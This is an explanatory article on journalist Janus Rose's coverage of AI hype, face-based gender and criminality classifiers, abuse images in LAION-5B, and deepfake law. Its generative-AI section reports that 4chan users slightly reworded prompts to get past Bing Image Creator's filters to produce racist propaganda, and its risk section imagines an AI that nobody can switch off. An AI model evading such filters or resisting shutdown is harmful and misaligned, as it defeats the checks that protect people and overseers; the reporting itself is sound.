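# Janus Rose's journalism on AI hype, ethics and surveillance

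## Who Janus Rose is and the debate she writes in

Janus Rose is an American journalist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), surveillance and the people on the receiving end of both. She was a senior editor at Motherboard, the technology section of the media company Vice, and since 2025 she has written for 404 Media, a technology news site that former Motherboard journalists own. Her articles deal with software that classifies people by their faces, with synthetic sexual images, with the pictures and texts that companies collect to build AI systems, and with what those companies promise. (She is not the pseudonymous "janus" who studies language models.)

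### Career

Rose had been writing about technology and privacy for more than a decade when Motherboard hired her in July 2019, according to *Vice-owned Motherboard makes two new hires* (Thompson, 2019). Thompson reports that she had written for The New Yorker, Slate and The Verge, among other publications. Her assignment as senior editor was "algorithmic justice, labor, and resilience". Algorithmic justice concerns who gains and who loses when software helps make decisions about jobs, benefits or arrests.

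She did research as well as reporting. In *I’m a trans woman*, an essay published in the magazine Dazed five months before she started at Motherboard, Rose (2019) introduced herself as someone who "researches machine learning and artificial intelligence". The essay reproduces a December 2018 post in which the artist Zach Lieberman praised her talk on "machine readable humans". Pioneer Works, an arts centre in Brooklyn, also hosted her for a technology residency. *Janus Rose*, the centre's biography of her, describes a "writer, researcher, and educator" who studies what machine learning does to activists and marginalised communities. The biography is undated, so the residency could have come before or after she started at Motherboard. Most of her biographies use the word "educator", but none names a school or a course.

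Motherboard covered science and technology in long reports, blog posts and films. The call for pitches on its "about" page mentions spy gadgets, cryonics and the mystery of a 1987 television hack. Motherboard's parent company, Vice, was in trouble for much of Rose's time there. Investors had valued Vice at $5.7 billion in 2017. In 2023 it filed for bankruptcy, and a consortium led by the Fortress Investment Group bought it for $350 million (Fortune, 2024).

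On 22 February 2024, Vice's chief executive, Bruce Dixon, told staff in a memo that the company would stop publishing on Vice.com and lay off several hundred of its roughly 900 employees. Dixon called the old way of distributing articles "no longer cost-effective" and said Vice would become a studio, making material for other companies to distribute. Maher's *Vice Media to lay off ‘several hundred’ staff and stop publishing* (2024) reported the next day that staff did not know whether the existing site would stay online. Axios' *Vice Media partners with Savage Ventures to relaunch digital brands* (2024) reported that in May Vice formed a joint venture with Savage Ventures, a Nashville company, to revive Vice.com and several of its sections, including Motherboard. The record of Rose's editorship of Motherboard is from before this relaunch. The last article in Vice's list under her byline is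 dated 12 February 2024, ten days before the memo. Her later biographies describe the editorship as a past job and give no date or reason for its end.

By then four of her Motherboard colleagues, Jason Koebler, Emanuel Maiberg, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox, had already left. They launched 404 Media in August 2023, after Vice's bankruptcy sale. In the site's first announcement, they blamed the failure of companies like Vice on overheads, inflated valuations and the pursuit of growth at any cost, not on a lack of readers. They proposed to own the site themselves and fund it through subscriptions.

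Rose was not one of 404 Media's founders. The first article the site lists under her name is an essay against treating social media posts as political action. It came out shortly after Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, about a year after her last listed Vice byline. A blog reply, *Posting and Fascism* (2025), is dated 8 February. Two days later Aftermath, a writer-owned site about video games and the culture around them, published her "Fantasy At The End Of The World", whose subtitle is a call to "log off and put in the work". Her Aftermath author page, *Janus Rose*, lists one other essay, on militant resistance in the game Final Fantasy VII.

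### What her articles can show about her views

Rose has written news reports, first-person essays and at least one piece that 404 Media labels a "scene report". Some of these are better evidence of what she thinks than others.

Rose's news reports mostly show what she chose to cover and whom she quoted. Vice lists twelve articles under her byline from October 2023 to February 2024. Seven are about AI, and the rest range from a Canadian plan to ban a hacking gadget to the search for the composer of an old Weather Channel tune. The list is decent evidence that AI was her main subject in those months, but weak evidence that she held any particular opinion about it. Headlines add little evidence of her views, since editors write them at many publications. Jordan Pearson co-wrote one of the twelve, a piece on generative AI with "disaster" in its headline, so no sentence in it can safely be attributed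 to Rose alone.

Her opinions do appear in her news reports. Vice's *Child Sex Abuse Material Was Found In a Major AI Dataset* (2023) opens by saying the discovery shocked "everyone except for the people who have warned about" such things for years. Researchers made the discovery, but Rose added the credit to earlier critics and the weary tone. A different Vice list, *Janus Rose*, gives her title as senior editor, but it needs to be used carefully because it shows no bylines and includes articles missing from the bylined list.

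Rose's essays, in which she argues in her own name, are the best source for her views and can show them changing. In *You Can’t Post Your Way Out of Fascism*, she calls her colleagues' work against disinformation admirable, then says that recent years "have changed my own internal calculus" about it. But the essay relies on interviews with the sociologist Katherine Cross, and a claim that Rose quotes with approval is still Cross's claim. Critics' accounts of her views also need care. *Posting and Fascism* attributes to her the stance that "posting is useless", but omits her concession that journalists can still give people information they need to act.

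In *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again*, a scene report published by 404 Media in July 2026, Rose walks with a crowd of anti-technology protesters in New York to a mock trial of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The accusations at the trial are the witnesses' own, while the reflections between scenes are Rose's, including her remark that journalism works best as "a cultural placeholder", a sign that something happened. A report like this is good evidence that the event took place and of how it struck her. Her claim that "everywhere I go" people sense Silicon Valley's experiment failing is testimony about the places she goes, and it would take a survey to find out whether people elsewhere agree.

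Judging by their headlines and summaries, the nine pieces in 404 Media's *Janus Rose* are three first-person essays, this scene report, and five reports on what other people have made or done.

### The technical terms

In the textbook sense, an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as one for sorting names alphabetically. In her Dazed essay, Rose instead defines algorithms as "assertions about how the world should work, implemented through code". Her definition implies that somebody chose the steps and could have chosen others.

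In machine learning, a program derives its rule from a collection of examples called the training dataset. A spam filter, for instance, finds patterns in messages that users have marked as junk. LAION-5B, a training dataset that recurs in Rose's reporting, is part of what Fortune (2023) describes as an index of online images and captions, which developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. It covers billions of images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. To collect that many, developers rely on scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, usually without asking the people who made it or appear in it. A scraper might save every holiday photo on a photo-sharing site, along with its caption.

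Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video from patterns in their training data. When a user types "a dog in a raincoat", for example, Stable Diffusion generates a new picture of one. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a generative system for text. It repeatedly predicts what comes next. After "The capital of France is", the most likely continuation is "Paris". A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* reported that AI-generated sexual images of the singer drew millions of views on Twitter in January 2024.

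Facial recognition software matches a face in an image to a known person. Police might compare a still from a shop camera with a database of driving-licence photographs to get a name. Automatic gender recognition assigns a gender to a person from a photograph, video or voice. A camera in an advertising screen could log a passer-by as "female" without identifying them. Facial recognition can make errors that someone could check, such as matching a woman to the wrong licence. The problems with gender recognition start earlier, with the categories its designers supplied. In *From language to algorithm*, Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024) reviewed 50 research papers on facial and gender recognition and counted seven that considered trans and non-binary people.

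Predictive policing is the use of past crime and arrest data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. A department might feed last year's arrests into a program and send patrols wherever it predicts burglaries. This is the standard example of a feedback loop, in which a system's output shapes the data it later learns from, so that its first assumptions seem confirmed. If two districts have the same amount of crime, but police patrolled the north twice as heavily last year, they might have made 20 arrests there and 10 in the south. A program that assigns patrols in proportion to arrests would then send two cars north for every one it sends south. Officers make arrests where they patrol, so next year's arrests would again split about two to one. The forecast would look accurate, and the department couldn't tell from the data that the districts have the same amount of crime.

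### Present harms and existential risk

People who worry about AI disagree about which worry should come first. One group focuses on harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, surveillance, worsening conditions at work, and the use of people's pictures and writing without consent. The other focuses on existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. An example would be a system that takes control of its own operation and that nobody can ever switch off.

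The best reason for putting present harms first is that their victims can testify. A woman whose classmates share a fake nude of her can describe what it did, a court can name who is responsible, and a legislature can change the law and see whether that helped. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe in these ways. 404 Media's founders make a similar point about reporting when they write that Amazon's drivers know more about how a surveillance system is ruining their lives than a public relations executive does. Many critics who focus on present harms are also suspicious of AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can or will do that go beyond the evidence, often made by those who sell it. For example, a firm might announce that its chatbot will replace lawyers because it passed a bar exam. They say that a warning that the same product could end the world also advertises its power, and that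 when a parliamentary hearing is spent on extinction, nobody asks where the training data came from. This is a fair point about incentives, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true, and many of the people who give it have nothing to sell.

People who put existential risk first are most concerned that nobody can learn from an extinction. A wrongful arrest can lead to a lawsuit and then a better rule, but a permanent catastrophe leaves no chance to try again, so they believe prevention has to begin before there is the kind of evidence that present-harm critics ask for. They also argue that small probabilities matter when the stakes are this high. A one per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting the generations who would never be born. The weakness of this argument is that no record of past cases supports one per cent or any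 other figure, and multiplying a guess by an enormous loss can justify almost anything. Defenders reply correctly that acting as if the chance were zero is also a guess, but that does not settle how much money or attention the risk deserves.

Another group in the debate wants AI built fast and with few limits. It is easily mistaken for the existential-risk camp because both talk about immensely powerful future machines, but people who expect AI to cause extinction generally want the opposite. In the week of the Swift images, Maiberg, writing for 404 Media, blamed "techno-optimists" such as the investor Marc Andreessen, and the wider "let it rip" contingent, for the images and for an "uncensored" chatbot that a neo-Nazi leader was recommending to followers. People in the existential-risk camp may agree with Maiberg about who is being reckless.

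How much the two worries compete depends on the policy. Independent audits or legal liability for developers could address both. A rule that applies only to the largest and most expensive systems addresses the fear of catastrophe but doesn't cover a face-swapping program that runs on a teenager's laptop. Requiring consent for the use of someone's photograph would protect the classmate whose picture the teenager uses, but it wouldn't address a system that could help design a pathogen.

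## Software that reads gender and criminality from faces

Chelsea Manning, the former US Army analyst who leaked military files, helped edit the issue of Dazed for which Rose wrote her 2019 essay. Manning had asked seven activists which problem facing trans and non-binary Americans got too little discussion, and Rose chose software. Rose defines algorithms as assertions about how the world should work. By that definition, a program that sorts faces into "male" and "female" amounts to an assertion that there are two genders and that a camera can detect which one a person has. She thinks both claims are false, but the program will still give an answer for every face.

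She worries most about somebody using that answer to decide who gets something they need, such as healthcare or access to a bathroom. Her real example is much less harmful. In 2017 an advertising screen at a pizza restaurant in Oslo crashed, and a Reddit user could see from the display that it was sorting pedestrians by gender, ethnicity and age. Rose says the screen advertised pizza to men and salad to women. One crashed screen is weak evidence of how common such systems were, but it illustrates her definition well, because somebody's opinion about what women eat had become a rule without the people walking past having any way of knowing.

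The evidence about the researchers who build these systems is better. Os Keyes of the University of Washington reviewed 58 research papers and found that more than 90% treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable, according to Biometric Update's *Researcher says facial recognition models perpetuate discrimination against trans people*. Rose later cited the figures as 95% and 72%, or about 55 and 42 of the papers. Keyes counted the papers' assumptions but did not measure harm to people, and a company could in principle build its product on different assumptions.

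In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues ran Instagram portraits through gender classifiers from companies including Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, and compared the results with the hashtags people had used to describe themselves. The classifiers were wrong about 2% of the time for cisgender people (those whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth), about 13% for trans women and about 30% for trans men. They were wrong every time for people who called themselves non-binary, agender or genderqueer, because they had only two labels. Better training data might lower the error rate for trans men, but the classifiers would need more labels to classify this last group correctly.

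One team added non-binary people to its data and claimed 91.97% accuracy in classifying them. In a later report by Biometric Update, Keyes objected that a system that defines people's gender without their consent can't be "trans-inclusive". That objection would apply even to a classifier that made no mistakes.

### The Wilmington dataset

The longest example in the Dazed essay concerns facial recognition rather than gender recognition. Researchers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, led by the computer scientist Karl Ricanek, wanted software that could match images of the same person from before and after hormone therapy. Their examples came from "transition timelines", YouTube videos in which trans people document a year or more of treatment, largely to show other trans people what to expect. Rose points out that many people transition partly to avoid being linked to an old name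 and appearance. Software that makes the link from archived photographs would out them.

Ricanek said the idea came from a class he had challenged to break facial recognition. A student showed him a slideshow that a trans person had made from two years of daily snapshots, and he decided no existing system could match the first face to the last. He presented this as a border-security problem, saying a terrorist might take hormones to get past a checkpoint. Rose rightly called that premise ridiculous, since hormones take years to change the body and some of the changes are permanent. A more sensible reason for the research is that trans travellers may also have trouble at a border if their faces no longer match their passport photographs, but Ricanek could have asked them first.

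In *Feeling fixes* (2022), Keyes and Austin investigated how the team had made the dataset and who had received it. Both are trans, and they wrote about their own anger and unease as part of the audit. They obtained about 90 emails from 2013 to 2017 through a public records request, and these contradicted much of what Ricanek had told journalists. He had said that the videos were licensed for reuse, but every video the auditors could identify was under YouTube's standard licence, which forbade it. He had also said that the team shared only links and had stopped sharing them in 2014, but outside researchers were still getting access in 2017, and the link to the data still worked in April 2021.

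Kayser-Bril reported in *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online* that that link led to the videos themselves, including some that their owners had since deleted or made private. Of 16 people who had obtained the data for reuse, one felt too uneasy to work with it.

Rose had written in 2019 that the team took the videos without consent, and the emails support her. In one from 2015, Ricanek's colleague Gayathri Mahalingam told an outside researcher that the team had no written consent from the people shown. But the university had only fragments of its email from before 2014, so messages asking for permission could have existed and been lost.

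Ricanek says they did exist. He told Motherboard, for its December 2022 article *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years*, that he had written to everyone he could find and that nobody had refused. Chase Ross, one of eight people from the dataset whom Motherboard tried to reach, was "literally shocked" to hear of it. The university's ethics board said it had not required an application because the videos were public. Rose was on Motherboard's staff when the article was published, but Vice's copy has no byline, so it can't count as evidence of her views.

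He also accused Keyes of hacking his Dropbox, the online storage that held the files. Motherboard reported that this was untrue, and that the university had included the link and a password for it in the records it handed over. The audit found that the link needed no password. Ricanek was more candid about the harm, recalling that a woman from one of the videos had told him the exposure of her old pictures was her "biggest nightmare". He said he hadn't thought of that at the time. Five days after the interview, he showed images from the dataset at a federal conference on identification, with small yellow blocks covering the subjects' eyes.

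Kayser-Bril gives the dataset's size as about 10,000 pictures, while Keyes and Austin give more than a million. Both are probably right. The larger figure is a count of video frames and likely covers everything in the videos, while the smaller one is likely the number of pictures the team picked out. Ricanek's web page for the dataset, which The Verge quoted in 2017, gave an average of 278 images per person, or 10,564 for 38 people. A million frames would be about 26,000 per person, or just under 15 minutes of video at 30 frames a second.

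### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

Rose's criticism of the Stanford study is weaker. She dismisses it in a few sentences, saying the software "can't actually tell if someone is queer". The researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, used someone else's face-recognition neural network, unchanged, to turn photographs from dating sites into lists of numbers. They then fitted a separate statistical model to predict sexual orientation from those numbers. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81% of the time. For women the figure was 71%. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

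*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated the work with 20,910 new photographs, also from dating sites. The software scored 68% for men and 77% for women. If Rose meant that the software does no better than chance, she was wrong.

It is much less clear what the software picks up on. Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones in the womb shape both the face and sexual orientation, which would make gay people's faces "gender atypical". To check this, they trained another classifier to tell men from women and used its estimate that a face was female to measure femininity, according to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*. Part of their evidence therefore rests on a gender classifier, a kind of software Rose objects to.

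Critics led by Blaise Agüera y Arcas proposed more ordinary explanations, such as glasses, make-up and the angle of a selfie. They found that eight yes/no questions about grooming and lifestyle could separate gay from straight women 70% of the time without a photograph. Leuner's own tests support both sides. When he blurred the pictures until little but colour remained, software still reached 63% for men and 72% for women, which is hard to explain by bone structure. But camera angle did not correlate with orientation, and the predictions held up when he controlled for glasses and facial hair. He left open how much comes from the face and how much from the way people present themselves. Until someone settles that, Rose has good reason to compare the biological claim to physiognomy, the old pseudoscience of reading character from faces.

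A program can also do better than a coin toss and still be far from able to tell who is gay. Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 men are gay, and a program is right about 80% of the gay men and 80% of the straight ones. It will flag 40 gay men and 190 straight men, so more than four in five of the men it flags will be straight. Rose's "can't actually tell" is accurate in that everyday sense.

But a government that persecutes gay people might not mind the errors. Leuner counted at least eight countries where homosexuality could carry the death penalty. Kosinski defended publication as a warning about this danger, while the psychologist Alexander Todorov thought even discussing such software might encourage repressive governments to try it. Rose's fear of the technology doesn't depend on whether it works, and she would have done better to say so than to base her argument on its failure.

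### The face of a criminal

In her Dazed essay, Rose says that the Stanford study and a Chinese study that claimed to detect criminals from their faces both create a feedback loop. This is wrong for the Stanford study, which took its labels from what people reported about themselves and never fed its predictions back into the data. It is closer to the truth for the Chinese study, which took its labels from the courts, because a conviction depends on what police and judges did as well as what the defendant did. The Chinese researchers conceded this in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), calling it "a serious oversight" to take convictions at face value. They also said they had expected their software to refute physiognomy.

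In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University made a similar claim in a paper called "A Deep Neural Network Model to Predict Criminality Using Image Processing". They claimed "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias", Hao reported in *AI researchers say scientific publishers help perpetuate racist algorithms*. More than 1,000 academics and technologists signed a letter asking the publisher Springer not to print the paper. Motherboard covered the letter in *Over 1,000 AI Experts Condemn Racist Algorithms That Claim to Predict Crime*, which also has no byline on Vice's copy. The signatories mainly argued that arrest and court data reflect whom police choose to arrest and how judges choose to rule, so any software trained on the data will repeat those choices. Springer then told Motherboard that it had rejected the paper.

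Software trained on such data can widen old imbalances as well as repeat them. If police send out patrols in proportion to past arrests, an imbalance persists, but if they react more strongly than that to a risk score, it grows. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might look somewhat different but each include 100 offenders. Police can make 60 arrests a year, and because they patrol the first group's neighbourhood more, they arrest 40 people there and 20 in the second group. Software trained on photographs of those arrested will link faces typical of the first group to a 4% arrest rate and faces typical of the second to a 2% rate. The department trusts these scores and moves some patrols to the first group's neighbourhood, which shifts ten arrests from the second group to the first and makes the split 50 to 10.

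| | Offenders in each group | Arrests, first group | Arrests, second group | Risk the software assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 100 | 40 | 20 | 4% and 2% |
| Year two | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5% and 1% |

After retraining, the software rates the first group five times as risky as the second, up from twice, although only the police have changed their behaviour. It would even seem more accurate than before if it were tested against arrest records.

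The loop forms only if police act on the scores and somebody retrains the software on the results. A paper that nobody puts to use has biased labels but no loop, which is why the wording in Smith (2020), *AI experts warn against crime prediction algorithms*, is more careful than Rose's and says only that such research "could encourage" one. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, object more fundamentally, arguing that the promising results come from badly designed experiments and that the whole project is bound to fail. For example, if the criminals' pictures all come from police files and the others from the web, a program can score very well by learning what a police photograph looks like.

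### Whether bias can be patched

Rose discussed the criminality paper in "Algorithms Are Automating Fascism", a 2020 essay for Vice magazine that *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* credits to her. The essay is her fullest statement on the subject. It opens with more than 50 New York police officers surrounding the apartment of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist whom they accused of shouting into an officer's ear through a bullhorn. One officer held a dossier showing that the police had run facial recognition on a photograph from Ingram's Instagram page.

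Rose thinks discrimination by software goes deeper than technology companies tend to suggest when they describe it as human bias that has crept in and can be engineered out. She calls this bias "a kind of computational ideology" that puts into code the worldviews which keep people unequal. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told her that racism lies in who gets to design an algorithm, who applies it and to whom, rather than in the algorithm itself. Updating the software doesn't change any of those things. Rose's best illustration is White Collar Crime Risk Zones, a 2017 project that imitates predictive policing but maps insider trading and employment discrimination. The hotspots look odd only because police don't normally patrol for those crimes.

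She then answers the objection that accurate software would be fair. She accepts that training datasets full of white faces lead to more mistakes about people with darker skin, and cites a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. But she says a system that was right every time would still let police pick out protesters. A more accurate system would have prevented the Detroit arrest, but it would not have helped Ingram, whom a less accurate one might have missed.

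It isn't obvious what counts as accurate for a gender classifier. In July 2020 the US housing department proposed a rule telling federally funded homeless shelters to spot trans women by signs such as height and facial hair, to keep them out of women's shelters. A shelter enforcing that rule would consider software faulty if it classed trans women as women. Changing the software to suit the shelter would put more trans women on the street. This is the strongest support for Rose's view, because the harm comes from what the customer wants the software for.

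But "bias can't be patched" is too broad a conclusion to draw from it. False matches are partly an engineering problem, and reducing them is worthwhile even if every other objection remains. Rose's list of the ideologies at work, which includes white supremacy, patriarchy and settler-colonialism, is also little help to a city council deciding which systems to ban and which to repair, because she doesn't trace how each ideology gets into a particular program.

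She makes a similar stretch in the Dazed essay, where she says that some algorithms aren't "broken" but "operating exactly as intended". The Oslo screen was certainly meant to sort people, and the Wilmington software to match them. But nothing she cites shows that the makers meant to hurt anyone, and she says that harm can follow "regardless of the creator's good intentions". Her claim works if it means that the makers intended the sorting but not necessarily the damage.

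Rose also treats the criminality paper as a success for organised refusal, because it disappeared from Springer's site after the letter. Rose may be right, but Springer, as reported, confirmed the rejection to Motherboard without giving a reason.

### Police use and the law

The Vice essay mentions Clearview AI, the best-known company selling facial recognition to police, once, as the reason researchers built a tool for disguising photographs. By 2023, the company had scraped more than 40 billion pictures from sites such as Instagram and Venmo and converted each face into a list of numbers based on its geometry, according to Moritz College of Law (2023). When an officer uploads a photograph, the program converts the face in the same way and searches the database for the closest lists.

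BuzzFeed News found, from data running up to February 2020 and its own reporting, that more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 American public agencies had used the tool. They had searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, as Rose feared, but also for people who stormed the US Capitol, petty criminals and their own friends. Ideology doesn't easily explain the searches for friends, which look more like the result of an agency handing out a powerful tool without anyone checking how staff use it.

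After the protests of 2020, IBM stopped selling facial recognition to police and Amazon paused for a year. When Motherboard asked 45 other companies whether they would do the same, most didn't answer. The United States still has no federal law that specifically regulates the technology, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement has become one of Clearview's biggest customers.

The European Union has gone further. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned several of the practices Rose wrote about:

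- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview built its own
- using biometric data to infer a person's sexual orientation, race, religion or political opinions, among other traits
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits

The Act also forbids police to run live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Under certain conditions, police may still run a stored photograph through a database afterwards, as New York police did with Ingram's. The final rules on training data are softer than the draft, which Kayser-Bril thought would need a police infrastructure to enforce. The draft required data to be "free of errors and complete", and the final text adds "to the best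 extent possible".

European law bans software from inferring certain traits, but gender isn't one of them. The ban therefore doesn't cover a screen that sorts passers-by into men and women, though other European rules may apply.

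## Generative AI: scraped data, deepfakes and unreliable answers

By October 2023, anyone with a web browser could generate images with AI. That month Vice published "Generative AI Is a Disaster, and Companies Don't Seem to Really Care", by Rose and her Motherboard colleague Jordan Pearson. Motherboard had used Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which ran on OpenAI's image model DALL-E, to generate pictures of Mickey Mouse with an AR-15 rifle and Disney characters as guards at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where American soldiers abused detainees. Other users had generated pictures of SpongeBob flying a plane into the World Trade Center. A sticker made with a new AI feature in Meta's Messenger app apparently showed Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, bent over naked.

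Most of this is more embarrassing than harmful, as Rose and Pearson concede. Stella Biderman of the AI research group EleutherAI told them that the question is who, if anyone, gets hurt. In her view, a cartoon of Karl Marx in a dress hurts nobody, but a realistic picture that works as revenge porn could. In the article's more serious example, users of the message board 4chan were mass-producing racist propaganda with the Bing tool, slightly rewording their requests to get past its filters.

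Rose and Pearson blame haste. They point out that Microsoft had recently laid off its entire ethics and society team, and that both companies promised reporters they would keep improving. Microsoft replied that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. Neither the layoffs nor the headcount shows how carefully anyone tested the image tool. A separate Vice article on Meta's stickers quotes a similar complaint about companies rushing to chase trends, but also notes that OpenAI had built guardrails into DALL-E to block racy images.

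Biderman says nobody can make a general-purpose model safe, because what is safe in a primary school differs from what is safe elsewhere. Rose and Pearson agree that blocking everything unwanted is "effectively impossible", which seems to excuse companies such as Microsoft for failing to do it. They answer by comparing the tools to guns, which some people will always misuse, but which in this case "are being sold without safeties". That answer is reasonable, because an imperfect filter can still catch a request for Mickey Mouse with a rifle, and a company that knows its filter is imperfect can delay the release or limit who gets the tool.

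### The pictures in LAION-5B

In a December 2023 report for Vice on abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset, Rose wrote that companies "eager to claim their piece" of the market had ignored warnings about the training datasets behind their products.

Gizmodo explained that LAION-5B is a list of links to pictures with some descriptive data attached. Developers use the links to fetch the pictures, which LAION, the non-profit organisation that made the dataset, didn't store. LAION took the address of each image, and the descriptive text in the page's code, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model called CLIP then scored how well each text and picture matched, and LAION kept the pairs that scored high enough. Software had to choose the pairs because a person looking at five billion pictures for one second each would need about 158 years. The research project Knowing Machines, which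 investigated LAION-5B, observes that few people have ever spent time looking at what such datasets contain.

Every developer who follows a list of links ends up with copies of the material, so the list is less harmless than it may sound. The Wilmington researchers had also described their collection of trans people's videos as a list of links.

Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory searched with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that turns a picture into a numerical fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside checkers confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Those 3,226 are about one in every 1.5 million links. The real number is probably higher, since PhotoDNA can only detect pictures that somebody has already catalogued.

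Rose's December report gives the confirmed figure, "over 1,000". Four weeks later, in an article about Congress, she wrote that researchers had found over 3,000 such images, without saying that about two-thirds were only suspected. O'Brien and Hadero (2023) had done much the same in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*. Rose also wrote in January that developers had used the dataset to train almost every major AI system on the market. Her source, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, had said this only about image generators.

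Luccioni and Abeba Birhane had warned about LAION's data before. Birhane was the lead author of a recent paper on very large datasets, with Luccioni among her co-authors. Birhane wrote that the team had come across illegal content in LAION's data but left it out of the paper. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, also connects the Stanford finding to earlier research on the "dubious curation" of such datasets.

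Birhane added that the private datasets of OpenAI, Meta and Google were certain to be "much worse". Rose quotes this without comment, but Birhane couldn't have known it, because outsiders rarely get to examine those datasets, and a large company may filter its data more thoroughly than a non-profit can. Birhane was right about the secrecy, though. Researchers caught LAION because it had published its list, and after the scandal other companies could decide that publishing nothing is safer.

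Rose's report repeats a claim by AI ethics researchers that the size of these datasets makes them "effectively impossible" to filter. In the Stanford search, a research team found thousands of suspected cases with an existing tool, which suggests that filtering is possible, at least for known images. LAION could have run a similar search before it released anything, which strengthens Rose's charge of apathy. Her claim that nobody can be sure of having removed everything is more convincing.

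LAION took down LAION-5B and a smaller dataset, LAION-400M, when the findings came out. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reported that LAION later put LAION-5B back online with thousands of links removed. The removal helps people training new models but doesn't change existing ones because, as Luccioni told Rose, "you can't remove stuff that's already been trained on it".

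It isn't clear how much the abuse images affected what the models can produce. Hendrix raises the concern that they made fake abuse pictures more realistic. But image generators can combine what they learned from separate pictures, so removing the abuse images from the dataset wouldn't necessarily stop people from making such fakes. The children in the original pictures have a complaint either way, because each download made another copy of a record of their abuse.

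Rose ends with Luccioni's call for developers to rethink how they collect data, but neither explains what would replace scraping. Nobody could ask permission for five billion pictures, so requiring consent would probably mean much smaller datasets or paid licences. Rose reported in January that OpenAI had called it "impossible" to build its systems without copyrighted material. Even if that is true, needing the material does not give the company a right to it.

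### Sexual deepfakes and the law

On 16 January 2024, Vice published Rose's article about Congress under a headline saying that lawmakers were trying to stop AI nudes and scams "Because Celebrities Are Mad". The article starts with TikTok advertisements in which a robotic Taylor Swift promises viewers free cookware. It covers the No AI FRAUD Act, a bill that would have given everyone a property right in their own likeness and voice. The bill cited songs that imitated Drake and Justin Bieber. A similar Senate bill, the NO FAKES Act, had followed the fake Drake song.

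Rose doubted that a bill written with pop stars in mind would help anyone else. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specialises in online harassment, told her that people who misuse an ordinary person's image usually want to embarrass or harass that person, and rarely have enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile. This is the best argument in the article, because a right that people can enforce only by suing is of little use against a classmate with no money.

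Rose also objected that people who weren't famous would have to prove harm. This objection is less convincing for sexual deepfakes, since she wrote that the bill treated any sexually explicit fake as harmful.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raised a different objection, that people can sign property rights away. It warned that under the NO FAKES Act, record companies could hold the rights to performers' digital replicas and use them to avoid paying living musicians. If so, the stars who Rose thought would benefit could also lose out.

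Rose's next piece on the subject, "Taylor Swift Is Living Every Woman's AI Porn Nightmare", appeared nine days after her previous article. According to NBC New York, fake sexual images of Swift had drawn more than 27 million views and 260,000 likes on X in the 19 hours before X suspended the account that posted them. Within days, the White House had called the situation "alarming", Microsoft's chief executive had spoken about it on television, and X had promised changes to its moderation. 404 Media pointed out that the problem was already six years old.

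A less famous woman, Marjorie, told Scientific American's Contreras that she had repeatedly reported an account for posting deepfakes of her, but it stayed online. She wondered whether a woman had to be as famous as Swift to get them removed, though even Swift had to wait most of a day. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but these fit Rose's complaint.

Rose returned to the subject at 404 Media with a report on K-pop fans who call out other fans for making sexualised AI images of the singers. These victims are famous too, but the objectors are fans rather than lawmakers, so they can shame someone into stopping but can't make a platform delete the images.

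CNN (2025) reported that the first lady, Melania Trump, was backing the Take It Down Act, and President Trump signed the bill in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is a photograph or a deepfake. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

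Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to give victims a way to report such images. They must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this part of the Act.

Rose's complaint about celebrities applies less to this law than to the 2024 bills. The Act covers everyone, and its sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, campaigned for it with Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nudes of her. But Snapchat removed those images only after Cruz's office intervened, and most teenagers can't get that kind of help.

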